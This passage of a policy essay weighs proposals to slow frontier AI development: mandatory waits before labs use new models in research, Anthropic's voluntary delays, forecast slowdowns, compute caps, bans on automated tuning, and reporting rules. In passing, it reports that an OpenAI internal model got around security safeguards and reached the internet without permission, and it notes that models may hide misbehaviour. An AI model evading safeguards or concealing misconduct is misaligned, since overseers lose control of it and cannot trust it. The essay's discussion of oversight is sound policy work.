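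A company could still use its older models during the wait. If its code optimiser ran on last quarter's model, it would keep that optimiser and lose only the newer model's improvement over the older one. On PostTrainBench, for example, going back from Opus 4.8 to Opus 4.7 would lower a tuning agent's score by about four points.

The phrase "significantly greater capabilities" could become a loophole. Opus 4.8 scores only one point higher than Opus 4.7 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If a one-point gain didn't trigger the wait, a laboratory could make ten such gains in a row without ever waiting. If every small gain did trigger it, the agency would have to track dozens of internal versions, including those a laboratory makes by tuning an existing model for a few days.

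#### Anthropic's trial and delay

Anthropic is trying a shorter version on itself. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that after the company trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to improve later models' capabilities. Anthropic has also moved pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its own security and the model's alignment (how well its behaviour fits human values and intentions). WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others will follow, according to Diario TI.

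Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the full passage, in which he also says that American models are no more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Anthropic gave up between an eighth and a quarter of its lead over China, if that lead was 6 to 12 months.

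Outsiders can't easily check either measure. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or will see when it starts. Anthropic also decides for itself what counts as safety work during the 14 days. These are fair criticisms of the measures as evidence, but they don't show the delay is fake. The trial could still teach Anthropic how to block a model from some projects and how often staff want exceptions.

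### How much would these measures slow progress?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effects of Amodei's proposals the next day. Its computer model simulates a feedback loop in which researchers, AI systems and experiments produce better algorithms, which make AI more capable, and more capable AI does a larger share of the research. The group can change one part of the simulation, such as when a new model may start helping with research, and see how much later each milestone arrives. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the median results.

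| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

The figures for the longer wait assume it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. The results vary widely between simulations, so the medians are only a rough guide.

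#### Why a six-week delay becomes two or three days

In the same model, Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, mainly because Anthropic delayed one training run but continued its research. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

During those six weeks, researchers can keep improving algorithms, tuning existing models and running experiments, perhaps on chips the big run would have used. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, six weeks of progress makes them about 13% more efficient (3^(42/365) ≈ 1.13), so the delayed model would start with better methods than it would have had in November. Tuning tools help a lab recover the lost time because they work on models that already exist.

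The estimate of two to three days comes from one group's model, and that group wants a much stronger slowdown than Amodei does, but the general result is plausible. Anthropic said the delay was meant to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment before training started, and six weeks of extra security work could be valuable even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon.

#### Why a short wait can do more than a long delay

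A 14-day wait would apply to each new frontier model, so its effects would add up. If a new model scored four points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, it would raise a laboratory's research effort by 41%, at the earlier estimate of 9% per point. With a labour exponent of 0.55, that would speed up the laboratory's research by about 21%. The laboratory would therefore lose about 2.4 days of progress by working with the old model for another 14 days, or about 13 days of progress if the wait were 75 days.

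The cost grows if AI comes to do most of the research. A simple equation shows why:

growth of A at time t = g × A(t − τ)

A is AI capability, g is how fast it would grow without a wait, and τ is the length of the wait. Today's progress depends on the AI of τ days ago, because that is the newest model the laboratory may use. The solution is exponential growth at a lower rate r, where

r = g × e^(−rτ)

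| Time for capability to double without a wait | Slowdown from a 14-day wait | Slowdown from a 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3% | 12% |
| 3 months | 9% | 32% |
| 1 month | 22% | 54% |

The wait has little effect when progress is slow and a large effect when the feedback loop is fast. The equation leaves out human researchers and chip shortages, and it assumes that the company obeys the rule, so it illustrates how a wait works but is not a forecast.

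#### Caps on compute

Lifland prefers a cap on the compute that companies may use for AI research. Amodei would rather block models that reach certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety and security. A rough estimate from the formula in the section on capability growth, with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, is that halving research compute would reduce the pace of progress by 27%. To cancel out Kwa's estimated researcher uplift of 2.5, a cap would have to cut research compute by about two-thirds.

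A cap has a practical advantage, because counting chips is easier than measuring capabilities. But it would also slow safety experiments, unless the law exempted them, and it would give companies a strong reason to get more from each chip. Code optimisers like AlphaEvolve do this, so they would become more valuable to laboratories under a cap.

#### What a ban on automated tuning would do

A ban on renting out tuning services would hardly affect frontier AI development, and it would mainly hurt universities, small companies and firms like Bridgewater that tune models for their own work.

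A ban on automated tuning inside the laboratories would slow progress more. On METR's central estimates, a ban on all AI help with research would cut Anthropic's current pace of progress by about 38%. If automated tuning supplied a third of AI's contribution, which is only an assumption, banning only automated tuning would cut the pace by about 13%. The effect may be smaller still, because researchers would do some of the tuning themselves and use their agents for other work.

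### The case for restriction

The argument for slowing down is that safety work may not speed up as much as capability research. Chan and colleagues think safety work could be harder to automate because safety is harder to measure. Researchers can time a training script, but a model that seems honest may have learned to hide its misbehaviour. Governments and employers also need time to adapt, and AI doesn't necessarily shorten that time.

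Voluntary restraint is hard to sustain. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) argues that a company that holds back risks losing customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. In 2025, OpenAI changed its safety framework to allow weaker requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. But OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed training in the autumn of 2026 without a law requiring it. Lotz reports that OpenAI did so after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Companies sometimes stop for a few weeks voluntarily, but a law would let them do so without worrying that their rivals will carry on.

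#### Would people switch to free software?

People could still tune open-weight models on their own machines, so a ban on services like Tinker would make tuning less convenient but not stop it. A ban would also push users from providers that can check customers and close accounts to private machines, where nobody can do either.

This objection is much weaker against a limit on laboratories' own use of their newest models, because free software can't replace an unreleased model from Anthropic or OpenAI. A company that broke the rule would have to do so on its own computers, where employees and evaluators might notice.

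#### Would rivals abroad overtake?

Amodei rejects a full pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. A required wait that delayed American companies by two months would use up a sixth to a third of a 6-to-12-month lead. That loss seems acceptable once, but not if the required wait kept getting longer while Chinese companies continued at full speed.

Zvi thinks the American lead is larger in practice, because pushing the frontier forward is harder than catching up with it. If so, Chinese companies might slow down as they approach the American models. Lifland, however, concludes from a short lead that the US should pause as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate a deal with China, because reducing the risk to a very low level would take years.

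The political prospects for restrictions don't look promising. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump rejected the slowdown that Amodei proposed in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development. But the US and Chinese governments have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

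#### Would safety research suffer?

A ban on tuning services would hurt some of the people trying to make AI safer. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, was among the first users of the tuning service Tinker. Studying how a model behaves after further training usually requires doing that training, and researchers outside the big companies have few other ways to train large models.

Amodei's exemption would protect safety research inside the laboratories, but that research is hard to separate from capability research. Safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback to make AI follow people's wishes, and the method then helped turn language models into popular products. An agent that trains a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful. A narrow exemption would delay real safety work, while a broad one would let companies continue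 much of their capability research by calling it safety work.

One way to manage this would be to let outside evaluators review exempt projects. They would need to see what the agents were doing and where the results went. Zvi reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have let evaluators in but given them slightly less access than employees have, partly to protect trade secrets.

#### Is this regulatory capture?

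Regulatory capture happens when companies shape rules to suit themselves, for example by hindering smaller competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI chief, accused Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025) judged in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Clark and Amodei were sincere and that the disagreement about the technology was real. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Sacks made the same charge against Amodei's November plan.

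Sincere people can still propose rules that help their own company, so it is more useful to ask whom the rules would burden. Amodei's law would exempt smaller companies, and the waiting period would most burden whoever had the best model, which makes the charge of self-interest less plausible. The charge is more plausible for the capability thresholds, because a company that already has a strong model and a large safety team could meet a new standard more easily than a rival trying to catch up.

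A law could reduce this advantage by setting standards that don't match any one company's existing methods and by having an independent agency choose the thresholds. Anthropic also opposes two things that a company seeking protection might want. Amodei thinks states should be free to pass stricter laws and that obeying an AI law shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits.

### Would mandatory reporting work better?

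Reporting would not slow progress by itself, but governments would learn from it how fast AI research is accelerating. They need to know this before they can judge whether a restriction's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. The public now depends on what companies choose to release, as it did with METR's redacted report on Anthropic.

Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly with only industry-wide totals made public. They suggest starting with how companies divide their compute, how much they spend on computing compared with staff, where they use AI for high-stakes decisions, and how often AI systems subvert their instructions. According to Zvi's *Being Against Handoverism*, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, wants reports on how much of the research process companies have automated.

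A combined total hides each company's figure less well when there are few companies. If only three contribute, each could subtract its own figure and learn the sum of the other two. Full figures might therefore have to stay with the government, and the public would have to rely on officials' judgement instead of METR's.

A reporting law would also have to say whether companies should compare their current pace with their past pace or with the pace they would have without AI. If the law let them choose, they could report whichever comparison suited them. Staff surveys would be a poor basis for either comparison.

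Zvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has suggested using the loss of its pretrained models to help pace frontier AI development. Loss is easy to measure, and staff enthusiasm can't easily distort it. But it leaves out post-training, so a laboratory could use tuning agents to make a pretrained model much more capable without changing this measure. To cover automated tuning, companies would have to report separately on gains from post-training and on the compute and staff time used to produce them.

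Companies could also write reports that comply with the law but reveal little. Zvi notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and keeps another for its own decisions. Independent checks would help, ideally by evaluators who can compare a report with the company's internal records.

A reporting rule would do less harm than a restriction if the evidence of acceleration turned out to be wrong. It would have wasted some staff time, while a 90-day wait would have delayed useful products and given rivals an advantage. Reporting alone would not be enough if the evidence turned out to be right, but a government that already had the figures could introduce a waiting period sooner and check whether companies were following it.

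Quarterly reports would probably be frequent enough at today's pace. But if capability started to double every month, a regulator who read in April about January's capabilities would be three doublings behind, so the law would need to let evaluators issue warnings between reports.
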